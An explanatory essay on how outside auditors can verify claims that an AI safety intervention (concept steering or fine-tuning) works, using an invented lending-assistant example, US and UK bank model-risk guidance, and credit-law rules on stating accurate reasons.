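# What counts as auditable evidence that an AI safety intervention works as described

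## Safety interventions and what an auditor can see

A safety intervention is a deliberate change that a developer makes to an AI model, or to the way the model runs, to reduce a harmful behaviour, such as giving out instructions for a weapon or treating loan applicants differently because of their ethnicity. When a developer announces such a change, it usually says what it did and what the model no longer does as a result. Customers and regulators can rarely check either statement themselves, so an outside auditor has to do it. The difficulty of the audit depends partly on the kind of change and partly on how much of the system the developer lets the auditor see.

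On 3 December 2026 the White House said that six US companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December to monitor model safety (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). The pledges are voluntary, and Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

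### Weights, activations and directions

A language model is a calculation that converts text into numbers, passes them through a stack of layers, and produces a score for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The weights are numbers in that calculation that are set during training and then stay the same for every input. The activations are the numbers the model computes internally while processing each input, so they differ from input to input. Gemma-3-12B, an open model from Google, has about 12 billion weights and 48 layers, and each layer produces a new list of activations for every token.

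That list can contain thousands of numbers. Mathematically, it is a point in a space with one dimension per number, and many concepts seem to correspond to directions in that space. Researchers call this idea the linear representation hypothesis. Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) review the evidence for it in *From Weights to Activations*, with examples including sentiment, language, truthfulness and political ideology.

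To find a direction, researchers usually run the model on many inputs that have some property and many that lack it, average the activations within each group, and subtract the second average from the first. The result is a list of numbers that points from "without" towards "with", which a person then names. An internal variable paired with a human description of what it stands for is called a concept, and the description is the part more likely to be wrong. For example, if the inputs about one ethnic group also mentioned different towns from the other inputs, the direction would reflect both differences, and the label "ethnicity" would be only partly right.

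The hypothesis is an approximation. Ostermann and colleagues need roughly linear structure only to be common and stable enough that pushing along a direction has predictable results, even if the hypothesis fails for some concepts or layers. They also cite work showing that many methods for matching a model to a human-readable algorithm become vacuous without the assumption of linearity.

### Fine-tuning and concept-level interventions

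Fine-tuning is further training that changes a model's weights using examples or rewards. Suppose a bank's chatbot is curt with customers who complain. The developer writes a few thousand courteous replies to complaints and trains the model on them, adjusting its weights so that its replies become more like the written ones. The developer can say exactly which examples it used and how long the training ran, but that information alone doesn't show what changed inside the model. The model may have become polite to customers who complain, to customers who use the word "complaint", or to everybody.

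The technique has many versions. Full fine-tuning can alter every weight, while low-rank adaptation trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the originals unchanged. Reinforcement learning from human feedback replaces the written replies with a score that developers derive from people's preferences. Ostermann and colleagues judge that full fine-tuning usually improves the behaviour it targets but is hard to reverse and prone to unintended drift elsewhere.

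A concept-level intervention raises, lowers, removes or replaces a named concept inside the model. It is called steering when the developer edits the activations while the model runs and leaves the weights unchanged. The best-known example is a harmless one from May 2024. The developer Anthropic found a combination of neurons in its model Claude 3 Sonnet that became active whenever the input mentioned or showed the Golden Gate Bridge, and turned that concept up. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* reports that the model recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll when asked how to spend $10, and wrote about a car that longed to cross the bridge when asked for a love story.

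The basic recipe has three steps. The developer picks a concept, computes its direction, and adds a multiple of that direction to the activations at chosen layers while the model generates text:

new activation = old activation + strength × direction

A negative strength steers the model in the opposite direction. Ostermann and colleagues compare fine-tuning to reshaping a landscape and steering to deflecting a path across it. To undo the steering, the developer stops adding the vector.

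Steering leaves a model's weights unchanged, so an auditor cannot tell from a copy of the weights whether steering is switched on. Ostermann and colleagues warn that developers can apply steering dynamically, which complicates accountability in deployed systems. They also warn of side effects, because a model often stores several concepts in overlapping directions and steering one may change another. Finally, they caution that changing a behaviour this way can give a misleading sense of having understood it.

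### Two questions inside "black box"

Anthropic contrasted its edit to Claude with fine-tuning, which it described as using extra data to create "a new black box" that adjusts the old one. Shortening this to "black-box fine-tuning" conflates whether the developer can say what the change does inside the model with whether the auditor can look inside.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, had already separated the two meanings of "black box": a function too complicated for any human to comprehend, and a function that somebody owns and keeps secret. Her main example of secrecy is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again. She reports that a model with three rules, using only age and number of past crimes, predicts about as well. The task therefore did not require a model too complicated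 to understand, so that cannot be why COMPAS was closed.

For safety interventions too, whether an auditor can inspect a change is a separate question from whether anyone can explain it. A developer can hand over a fine-tuned model's weights from before and after training, along with the training examples and the code, and the auditor may still be unable to state in words what the training did. Golden Gate Claude was the reverse case. Anthropic could name the concept it had amplified, but the public got only a chat window for 24 hours. Users could see the model's fixation on the bridge, but they couldn't tell from the chat alone whether it came from an internal edit or an instruction in the prompt. Anthropic said there was no such instruction and published a research paper on the method, which is better evidence than the demonstration was.

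When a developer says "we suppressed X," outsiders have only the developer's word for it until someone gets access to whatever would confirm it. A concept-level intervention is therefore not transparent just because its description names a concept.

### Levels of access

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, set out the vocabulary that much later work uses.

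With black-box access, an auditor can choose the system's inputs and analyse its outputs. This is enough to run test sets, try to provoke failures by hand, and use automated searches that need only the outputs. One bad output is enough to show that a problem exists, but black-box testing is much weaker for showing that a problem is absent, because no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about the system without further assumptions.

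Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as some of its activations or the probability it gave to each possible next token. With the probabilities, an auditor can see when a model that answered "no" was almost as likely to answer "yes", which the output alone would not show.

White-box access lets an auditor inspect the model's weights, activations and gradients (numbers that measure how the output would shift if some part of the calculation changed slightly) and fine-tune the model. The auditor can then build stronger attacks, alter activations directly, and search for the internal traces of a concept. Fine-tuning also helps the auditor test whether a behaviour has been removed or is still present but inactive. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which training on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a language model's safety measures.

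Casper and colleagues use sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its user, to illustrate what access to a model's internals adds to an audit. An auditor with black-box access can compare the model's answers to conservative and liberal users. An auditor with white-box access can also train a classifier to predict from the model's activations which kind of user it is dealing with. If the classifier fails, that is stronger evidence against political pandering than many even-handed answers, though Casper and colleagues add that such methods are imperfect. For developers who worry about theft, they describe an intermediate arrangement, "de facto white-box" access, in which the auditor can run any analysis on the model through an interface but cannot copy its weights.

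Casper and colleagues call the remaining category outside-the-box access, which means access to documentation: training data, source code, settings, deployment details and the findings of internal tests. It is independent of white-box access, so an auditor may be able to read the training data but not query the model, or the reverse. For judging an attempted fix, they single out the fine-tuning dataset and both the old and new weights as the things to ask for.

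In practice auditors often get less than this. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers often still restrict outside evaluators to black-box access, with little technical information and days rather than weeks to work. Two outside groups, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The paper therefore treats time as part of access. This seems correct, since an auditor with full access for three days may learn less than one who can only query the model but has two months. Researchers disagree about which conclusions black-box access can support, but even *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), which stresses its strengths, presents it as the minimum.

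### Audits and evaluations

An evaluation measures how a model behaves under particular conditions. For example, a researcher might change the names on a thousand loan applications and count how many of the model's recommendations change. The count does not establish whether the model is acceptable.

An audit is an independent judgement against stated criteria. Someone has to say beforehand what result would be acceptable, and someone other than the developer has to decide whether the system meets that standard. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside scrutiny of the leading AI developers, describes an audit as drawing partly on verification, which means confirming whether a specific claim is true, such as a figure for the computing power used in training. A qualified party examines an organisation's records, technology and claims, and gives assurance that the stated information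 is accurate or that the organisation meets the relevant standards. Under the proposal, auditors would also be free to set their own metrics, because a company that chooses the test can strongly influence the result.

An audit can therefore reach an unfavorable conclusion even when the model passed every evaluation. The developer may have tested a different version of the model from the one its customers use, or run sound tests but set far too loose a criterion for passing. The distinction between an audit and an evaluation matters to anyone who has to sign an audit opinion, although usage is not settled. Casper and colleagues, for example, describe audits as "structured evaluations".

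### The lending assistant

In this invented example, the lending assistant is a language model that reads loan applications and recommends either "approve" or "refer", which sends the file to a human officer. Two vendors each offer a version they describe as safer. Vendor A says it suppressed the concept "ethnicity" inside the model, and Vendor B says it fine-tuned the model on 10,000 corrective examples. Both say ethnicity no longer affects recommendations.

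Vendor A's method has a real counterpart in hiring. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave language models résumés that differed only in signs of race or gender. Adding realistic detail, such as a company's description of its culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, produced differences of up to 12% in interview rates, even though the prompts warned against bias. The differences favoured Black over White candidates and women over men. Karvonen and Marks could edit the activations of the open models, so in those models they computed directions for race and gender by the subtraction method and neutralised them while the models ran.

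Neutralising here means moving each activation along the direction to the midpoint between the two groups. As a made-up example in two dimensions, suppose one group averages (3, 1) and the other (1, 1). The direction is the first coordinate and the midpoint on it is 2, so an applicant at (2.8, 5) moves to (2, 5). The second coordinate doesn't change, because the groups don't differ on it. After the edit, the gaps were typically under 1% and always below 2.5%. A cruder edit, which sets each activation's component along the direction to zero, damaged some models so badly that they stopped giving valid answers. "Suppressed" can mean any of several operations, so an auditor needs to know which one Vendor A means.

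For Vendor B, the closest real evidence is *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026), a preliminary draft by two researchers at the Bank of England. They built 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that matched on income, credit score and loan, but differed in whether the applicant's name was typically Black or typically White. They gave the pairs to a version of Gemma-3-12B that Google had fine-tuned to follow instructions and respect policies on bias. Approval rates were even across the two groups. Inside the model, though, the average difference between the two sets of activations grew from zero to about 1,200 by the second-to-last layer. Tripathy and Buckmann could reverse nearly all of the decisions by adding a multiple of that difference back in at sensitive layers. Pushing applications with White names towards the Black average changed decisions, while the opposite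 push did little. In another model, Qwen2.5, this pattern was reversed.

The experiment shows that a model's recommendations can be even across races while its activations still hold information about race in a form that could alter those recommendations. It does not show that a statement like Vendor B's is false, because the pushes were up to 40 times the average difference, far more than a change of name produces, and without the pushes the names made no difference to the decisions. Tripathy and Buckmann also found more ordinary ways to bring out the bias, including reworded prompts and a further round of fine-tuning that changed fewer than 6,000 adjustable numbers in a single layer.

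Vendor B has made no claims about its model's internals, so none of this contradicts its description. Vendor A also claims to have suppressed a direction that tracks ethnicity. If that direction tracked neighbourhood instead, Vendor A's account would be wrong even if the model's recommendations did not differ by ethnicity.

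## Turning a description into checkable claims: the example of bank model validation

Both vendors of the lending assistant say that ethnicity no longer affects recommendations, but an auditor can't test a statement this vague. It could mean that ethnicity has no effect or only a small one, and it could describe how the system behaved in the vendor's laboratory or how it behaves at the bank today. The auditor therefore starts by rewriting each description as claims that could turn out to be false.

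Five claims cover most of what people mean when they say a safety intervention works as described. The presence claim is that the deployed system contains the intervention. The effect claim is that the intervention changed the target behaviour by the stated amount. The mechanism claim is that the change happens for the stated internal reason. The selectivity claim is that other behaviour did not get materially worse, and the durability claim is that the effect survives new inputs, later updates and time.

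Any of these claims can be false while others are true. A vendor might build an edit that works well and then forget to switch it on in the bank's copy. If Vendor A's direction tracked neighbourhood, the effect claim could be true even though the mechanism claim was false. The edit might also remove exactly the concept the vendor named but leave the gap in place, because the model reaches the same recommendation using other information, such as the applicant's first language. Karvonen and Marks tried a cruder edit that broke some of their hiring models, and it would have failed on selectivity regardless of its effect on bias.

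### Five claims for each vendor

Suppose the bank has 8,000 pairs of test applications. The applications in each pair match on income, debts and everything else that should matter, and differ only in details that suggest the applicant's ethnicity, such as a name. The approval gap is the difference between the two groups' approval rates. The model's gap was 6 percentage points before either vendor intervened. These figures and the pass marks below are invented.

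| Claim | Vendor A: suppressed a concept | Vendor B: fine-tuned the model |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | The edit runs on every live application, at the layers and strength the vendor specified. Pass: no exceptions in 1,000 logged applications. | The live system runs the fine-tuned weights. Pass: the weights on every server are identical to those the auditor tested. |
| Effect | The edit cuts the approval gap from 6 points to under 1. Pass: the 95% interval for the gap lies wholly between −1 and +1; at most 3% of pairs get two different recommendations; the gap returns to at least 5 points with the edit off. | The corrective examples cut the approval gap from 6 points to under 1. Pass: the same limits on the gap and on differing pairs; the gap stays at 5 points or more after equal training on 10,000 neutral examples. |
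| Mechanism | The gap closes because the edit removes information about ethnicity. Pass: the direction separates applicants by ethnicity with 90% accuracy even when their neighbourhoods match; equally large edits along 100 random directions each close less than 1 point of the gap. | Vendor B makes no claim about the model's internals, so the auditor gives no opinion on them. |
| Selectivity | Recommendations are otherwise as good as before. Pass: on past loans with known results, the share of defaulters the assistant would approve rises by at most 1 point; gaps by sex and age grow by at most 0.5 points; fewer than 1 answer in 1,000 is invalid. | The same claim and pass marks as for Vendor A. |
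| Durability | The effect lasts. Pass: the edited model meets the limits on the gap and on differing pairs every quarter on new applications, and again before any change to the underlying model goes live. | The effect lasts. Pass: the model meets the same limits every quarter on new applications, and again after every further round of training. |

Vendor B's mechanism entry is nearly empty, which is not a fault, because a vendor that claims less has less to prove. But sales material often claims more than technical documents. If Vendor B's brochure said that the model "no longer registers ethnicity", that would be a mechanism claim, and the auditor would need a pass mark for it. The pass mark might be that a classifier trained on the model's activations predicts the applicant's group correctly at most 55% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Tripathy and Buckmann's experiment with an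 outwardly even-handed model suggests that almost any language model that reads applicants' names would probably fail.

The auditor needs to set the pass marks before seeing results, because there are many reasonable ways to measure a gap. Suppose an ineffective intervention has a 5% chance of passing any one test. If the vendor runs 20 independent tests and reports the best, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

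A pass mark also has to settle what happens when the measurement is uncertain. Let *n* be the number of pairs, *b* the number in which the assistant approves only the applicant from the first group, and *c* the number in which it approves only the applicant from the second. Then:

gap = (b − c) / n

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

With 2,000 pairs, *b* = 30 and *c* = 20, the gap is 0.5 points and the standard error is about 0.35. The 95% interval, roughly the gap plus or minus two standard errors, runs from −0.2 to 1.2. The vendor fails even though the measured gap is under the 1-point limit, because the data are compatible with a gap above it. With 8,000 pairs and the same proportions, the interval narrows to between 0.2 and 0.8 and the vendor passes.

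The limit on differing pairs covers differences that cancel out in the gap. If the assistant favoured the first group in 200 pairs and the second group in another 200, the gap would be zero, yet in 5% of pairs the recommendation would have depended on the details that suggest ethnicity.

The bank, its regulator or the law has to set the 1-point limit, because nothing inside the model determines the right one. The auditor then holds the vendor to that limit.

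### How US bank supervisors came to ask for evidence

Banks had to check whether their models worked long before language models existed. A bank that lends to a million people relies on statistical models to estimate who will repay, and a flaw in one can lose the bank a lot of money before anyone notices. US supervisors have written about how to check such models since at least 1997, when the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on credit scoring.

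In April 2011, the OCC and the Federal Reserve jointly issued the document that shaped the field. Most people know it by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), the third main federal bank supervisor, adopted it in 2017 with technical changes. SR 11-7 divided validation, the checking of a model by people other than its builders, into three parts: conceptual soundness, ongoing monitoring and outcomes analysis.

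On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced it with new guidance, which the Federal Reserve issued as *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2. The OCC's companion bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), also withdrew the 1997 guidance on credit scoring. SR 26-2 keeps the three parts of validation but ties the amount of checking more closely to what is at stake. A bank judges a model's materiality by its purpose and its exposure (how much business depends on its output). For an immaterial model, the bank may only need to list it, monitor its performance and watch for conditions that would make it matter more. A model used to decide which mortgages a large bank grants needs much more checking.

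The agencies recommend starting development with a clear statement of the model's purpose, and they expect validation to come before first use in most cases. If an urgent business need requires using the model sooner, they suggest telling users about its limitations and restricting or closely monitoring its use until validation is complete. An AI auditor could apply the same approach directly, since developers may also release a model before outside testing has finished.

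### Conceptual soundness and the mechanism claim

Validating conceptual soundness means assessing and documenting how a model was designed and built, including its assumptions, the developers' judgements, their choice of data and the tests they ran. With a traditional credit model, the validator can question specific relationships between inputs and scores. If the model gives a higher score to people with larger debts, the validator asks why, and it is a poor answer to say only that the data showed this pattern.

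This is the closest bank validation comes to the mechanism claim, because both concern why a model produces its output as well as the output itself. The match is loose because Vendor A's mechanism claim is about what happens inside the finished model, and a validator can find a design sensible without testing whether the finished model works as designed.

Reviewing the theory behind a model is also much harder when developers trained its billions of weights instead of choosing them by hand. The agencies address this in one sentence, accepting that a review of the theory matters in some cases but adding that a different kind of assessment may be "more practical" in others. Their two examples are interpretability measures and benchmarking, which means comparing the model with other models.

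That sentence allows a bank to use interpretability measures where a theoretical review is impractical, but leaves the bank to show that the measures work. A vendor could easily overstate it, because "more practical" refers to feasibility, and the Federal Reserve and its fellow agencies do not call the alternatives equally strong evidence. They don't define an interpretability measure, name an acceptable one or say how accurate it has to be. They then recommend critical analysis of the quality and extent of the evidence from development, which would presumably include any interpretability results.

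The two alternatives also test different things. Benchmarking the lending assistant might mean running it beside a simple scorecard and studying the applications on which they disagree. This can expose strange recommendations, but agreement reveals little about why the assistant recommends what it does, since both models could be using neighbourhood as a stand-in for ethnicity. An interpretability measure at least addresses the assistant's reasons. Benchmarking is therefore a poor substitute for looking inside the model when checking Vendor A's mechanism claim, even though the agencies mention the two together.

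### Outcomes analysis and the effect claim

Outcomes analysis compares a model's outputs with what later happened. Its best-known form is back-testing, in which a validator checks predictions for past cases against the known results. If a model gave a group of borrowers a 3% chance of default and 6% of them defaulted, it underestimated their risk. The agencies refer to errors that fall outside the bank's "established performance thresholds", which serve as pass marks, but they let each bank set the numbers.

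Outcomes analysis corresponds to the effect claim, but back-testing doesn't provide the comparison an effect claim needs. The claim is that the intervention changed the system's behaviour, so the auditor has to know what the system would have done without it. Suppose the approval gap among the bank's real applicants shrinks in the quarter after Vendor B's model goes live. The training may be responsible, or the bank may have opened branches in new areas and drawn a different mix of applicants. In the table, the auditor therefore switches Vendor A's edit off and compares Vendor B's model with one trained on neutral examples.

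Loan defaults are the easiest outcome to observe, and they show whether the lending assistant judges risk well. That bears mainly on selectivity, or whether its recommendations got worse in other respects. Both vendors make claims about how an applicant's name affects the recommendation. Even in banking, no later event shows what the assistant would have recommended to the same applicant under a different name, so the auditor has to create that comparison with matched applications.

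### Ongoing monitoring and the durability claim

Ongoing monitoring checks whether a model still performs as expected when products, customers, data or market conditions change. It corresponds closely to the durability claim. Just as a credit model built during a boom may fail in a recession, an edit tested on typed applications may fail when the bank starts accepting scanned letters.

Much of SR 26-2's account of monitoring concerns a model that stays the same while its surroundings change, though the agencies also list the frequency and scope of changes to the model among the factors that determine how often to validate it. For a language model, changes to the model itself can be the larger worry. Vendor A computed its direction from one set of weights, and if the company that supplies the underlying model releases a new version, the old direction may no longer represent anything in particular.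 A quarterly check would then come too late, so the table also requires a test before each change goes live.

### Effective challenge and the selectivity claim

The Federal Reserve and the other agencies use the term "effective challenge" for critical analysis by people with enough expertise to criticise the model, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organisation to bring about change. They add that the quality of a validation depends on how rigorous and effective the review is, rather than on where the reviewers sit in the organisation chart.

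All five claims benefit from this kind of scrutiny, but selectivity probably depends on it most. A vendor that set out to remove ethnic bias will test for ethnic bias, but nobody on the project has much reason to ask whether the assistant now refers more applicants over 60 to a human officer or has become worse at spotting forged payslips. Someone with the expertise to think of such questions and no stake in the launch has to ask them. SR 26-2 has no separate heading for side effects, so in a bank this work falls to whoever challenges the model.

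An outside auditor of an AI developer may have expertise and independence but lack the authority to hold a model back, which a bank's own validators can have. If the auditor was hired under a voluntary pledge, the developer can release the model even after a critical report. Auditors' independence and the level of assurance they can give also matter when they write an opinion.

### Vendor models and the presence claim

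Banks buy many of their models from vendors, who often keep the code, data or methods secret. The agencies acknowledge this but say that the principles still apply. They recommend that the bank or an outside party validate the product, and that the bank understand its conceptual soundness, design, development data and performance. They also recommend continued monitoring and outcomes analysis. When a vendor has customised a model for the bank, sound practice includes documenting, justifying and evaluating the adjustments.

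That last recommendation is the closest SR 26-2 comes to a presence claim, because a safety intervention is an adjustment and someone has to record what it was. But the record doesn't show that the adjustment is running. SR 11-7 came closer by including "process verification" in ongoing monitoring, meaning checks that all of a model's components were working as designed. SR 26-2 does not use the term. Banks also keep an inventory of their models, which helps an auditor establish which model is supposed to be in use.

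The agencies don't explain how a bank can understand the conceptual soundness of something it isn't allowed to see. With only the lending assistant's inputs and outputs, the bank can still measure the approval gap, look for side effects and repeat both tests every quarter. It cannot confirm that Vendor A's edit is running or that the edit acts on ethnicity. It also cannot confirm Vendor B's presence claim, but Vendor B makes no mechanism claim. If both vendors withhold their internals, more of Vendor A's description goes unchecked, even though it is the more informative one. The rules may change, because the agencies have proposed new guidance on risks from third parties. The Federal Reserve's *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026) shows that the agencies were still collecting comments in November.

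### What SR 26-2 does not cover

The agencies state that SR 26-2 contains no enforceable standards or prescriptive requirements, and that they will not criticise a bank for failing to follow it. In a footnote, they add that they may still act against violations of law, or against unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk.

The agencies also expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in total assets, although it may apply to a smaller bank that relies heavily on complex models or does business outside traditional community banking.

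The most important limit here is in another footnote, where the agencies exclude generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) and agentic AI (systems that take actions with some independence), calling both "novel and rapidly evolving". Other AI models remain covered. The lending assistant is a language model, so it is almost certainly excluded. A bank might argue that a model restricted to answering "approve" or "refer" works as an ordinary classifier, and the agencies' text contains no definition of generative AI that would settle the point. Because of the exclusion, the sentence about interpretability measures doesn't apply to most of the systems whose developers would like to rely on it.

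A bank still has to manage the risk of systems that fall outside SR 26-2. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell reads the guidance as leaving generative and agentic systems subject to the risk management expectations that apply to banks in general. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* complains that bankers now have to work out many of the details themselves, especially for AI agents.

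The agencies said in April that they would issue a request for information on model risk and banks' use of AI "in the near future". Such a request creates no new rules but gathers views before the agencies decide whether to act, according to The Financial Express' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*. The request was still only planned on 9 July, according to *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), a briefing by the consultancy CRA. There is no public sign that the agencies had issued it by early December 2026.

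In September, the umbrella group for state bank supervisors published questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use for AI, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). The group's members oversee about 79% of US banks. In November, the OCC (2026) issued a framework for examining banks' use of AI. The OCC calls AI "super intelligence", in line with a recent executive order. The framework is mainly for the generative and agentic systems that SR 26-2 leaves out, and it covers credit decisions among other uses.

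The OCC's framework sorts systems by what could go wrong rather than by how advanced they are. For example, a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. By that standard, the lending assistant deserves close attention even though it never refuses an application outright. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, adds that some model risk principles may be "instructive" for these systems, with adjustments for outputs that vary from run to run and for models that a third party continually updates. Before deployment and after any material change, a bank may also document what the system is and isn't designed to do, which data it can use and when a human must step in. An auditor could use those records to state the presence claim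 precisely.

None of this binds the banks. They are not even expected to use the framework to assess themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). If a vendor says its model "meets the OCC's AI standard," the claim is false because no such standard exists.

### The UK's broader definition

In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, published its supervisory statement SS1/23 in May 2023, and it took effect a year later. Its five principles cover model identification and risk classification, governance, development and use, independent validation, and measures to reduce model risk. The statement applies to banks that have permission to use their own models to calculate regulatory capital, rather than to banks above a certain size.

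The UK's SS1/23 differs from SR 26-2 in two ways that matter for the lending assistant. First, it defines a model broadly enough to include qualitative outputs and does not exclude generative AI, so a language model that recommends "approve" or "refer" can fall within it. Second, it suggests that banks consider how interpretable, explainable and transparent a model is when they rate its complexity, so a model that nobody can interpret may attract more scrutiny. In the US text, interpretability measures appear as a possible alternative to reviewing a model's theory. The UK use seems safer for an auditor, because it treats a lack of understanding as a risk without assuming that any particular measure provides understanding.

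SS1/23 is also firmer about vendor models. It expects banks to satisfy themselves that these models have been validated to the standard they apply to their own. Neither SS1/23 nor SR 26-2 is a set of rules, but SS1/23 sets out what the supervisor expects, whereas the US agencies have said they won't criticise a bank for departing from their guidance.

### Testing the analogy

Much of the bank method works for AI safety with little change. An AI auditor can ask for a written statement of purpose, set thresholds before testing, keep an inventory of the systems in use, put more effort where more is at stake, and give the work to people who didn't build the system. None of these steps depends on how the model works or what kind of harm it might do.

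Outcomes analysis is harder to transfer. Suppose a bank makes 10,000 loans and its model predicts that 3% of them, or about 300, will default within a year. If defaults were independent of one another, the standard deviation would be about 17, so 400 defaults would be nearly six standard deviations above the prediction and strong evidence that the model was wrong. Validators have to allow for the fact that real defaults cluster in recessions, and that a bank never learns whether the people it turned away would have repaid. Even so, within a year or two the bank has a large number of results that the model's builders couldn't influence.

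Some AI harms also occur often enough to measure. A chatbot that is curt with customers will be curt many times a day, and anybody can read the transcripts. An auditor can also count biased loan recommendations after building matched pairs. For harms like these, an auditor can test the effect claim about as well as a bank can test a credit model.

A severe harm, such as helping someone make a weapon, may happen once in millions of conversations or never. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. So 10,000 tests without a failure rule out only rates above about 3 in 10,000, with 95% confidence. A system that passed all of those tests and handles 100 million conversations a year could still have about 30,000 failures a year.

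The calculation is also optimistic because it assumes that the tests resemble real use. Most loan applicants aren't searching for wording that makes the model fail, but people who want dangerous help may be. The developer might never learn of a failure, because the user acts on the answer elsewhere. Morrison Foerster notes that monitoring under the OCC's framework may cover rare events that could cause material harm, as well as average performance. Such monitoring can stop a harmful answer or limit the damage, but a year without known failures doesn't prove that the underlying model is safe.

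Banks have this problem as well. International capital rules, for example, require enough capital that credit losses should exceed it only once in a thousand years, and no bank has a thousand years of data. For such models, banks have to rely on theory, comparison with other models and margins of safety. This is a reason to be modest about those models, and it doesn't justify confidence about AI. Banks can also check parts of such a model, such as its predictions of ordinary defaults, against plentiful data. It's less clear what the equivalent would be for weapons advice. Auditors could count how often an AI model gives mildly harmful help, but the model might handle extreme requests differently from mild ones.

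Banks also have more reason than AI developers to find faults in their models. SR 26-2 defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences, and a bank that trusts a bad credit model loses its own money. Most of the harm from a faulty AI model can fall on people who never bought it. When a bank's model discriminates in lending, much of the harm similarly falls on the applicant, which is one reason the law gives applicants a right to an explanation.

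For rare harms, an auditor has to rely more on the mechanism claim, since a good account of why a model refuses dangerous requests could cover requests that nobody has tried. Banks rely on conceptual soundness in a similar way, but they can usually find out later if they were wrong. When the auditor won't get that later correction, they should ask for stronger evidence of mechanism than a bank validator would. They should also write the effect claim no more broadly than the tests allow, such as "no failures in 30,000 attempts, which rules out a rate above about 1 in 10,000 on requests like these" rather than "the model no longer does this".

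## What credit-scoring law asks of an explanation

SR 26-2 excludes generative AI, but a US bank that refuses someone a loan must give reasons whatever technology it used. Congress created that duty in the 1970s, so regulators and judges have had decades to work out what makes a stated reason accurate. An auditor of a safety intervention has a similar problem, because they must judge whether a developer's account of why its model changed is accurate.

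### The US duty to give reasons

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) bars lenders from discriminating by race, sex, age and several other characteristics. It also requires them to explain any "adverse action", such as refusing an application, closing an account or declining to raise a credit limit. The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) sets out the details in Regulation B. A lender normally has 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant. It must give the specific, principal reasons for its decision, and can't just say that the applicant scored too low or didn't meet its internal standards.

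In its official commentary on the rule, *Comment for 1002.9*, the CFPB adds that the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". If the age of the applicant's car was a principal reason, the lender has to mention it, even if the applicant can't see how it relates to repaying a loan. The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can write "length of residence" rather than "too short a period of residence". The CFPB thinks more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant.

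A reason is accurate in this sense if it matches what the lender's system did, even if it is a bad reason for refusing credit.

The lending assistant never refuses anyone outright, but a human officer may refuse an applicant whose file it refers. Under the commentary, if a scoring system neither approves nor refuses an application, and an officer then assesses and refuses it, the lender must give reasons from both stages. The CFPB has scorecards in mind rather than language models, but by the same logic the bank would need to know why the assistant referred the file as well as why the officer refused it.

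### Two circulars that no longer apply

The CFPB concluded in circular 2022-03, *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022), that lenders may not use an algorithm so complex that they cannot give specific and accurate reasons, and that a lender's failure to understand its own methods is no defence. According to the circular, requiring reasons discourages discrimination, because lenders know they will have to explain themselves, and helps applicants improve their credit or correct a mistake.

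The most important part of that circular for an auditor is a footnote on post-hoc explanation tools, which take a model's output and estimate which inputs drove it. The CFPB pointed out that these tools only approximate the model, so lenders must be able to validate the approximation, which may be impossible for less interpretable models.

The CFPB's sample letters include a checklist of common reasons. In Circular 2023-03, the CFPB said that a lender can't tick the nearest item when none describes the factor it used.

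The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, in *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025). They were among 67 guidance documents it withdrew, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025). The CFPB called the withdrawal "not necessarily final" and said it did not intend to prioritise enforcement against firms that departed from the guidance in the meantime. There is no sign that it had reissued either circular by early December 2026.

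The withdrawal left the law itself unchanged, because the circulars only interpreted it. ECOA, Regulation B and the commentary still require accurate reasons, and the commentary on the sample forms already ruled out ticking the closest item. A vendor would be wrong to tell a bank that it may now refuse people without explanation, or to cite circular 2022-03 as a current requirement to validate explanation tools. Validating them is now a matter of common sense, since a lender that has never checked its tool doesn't know whether the tool's reasons are accurate.

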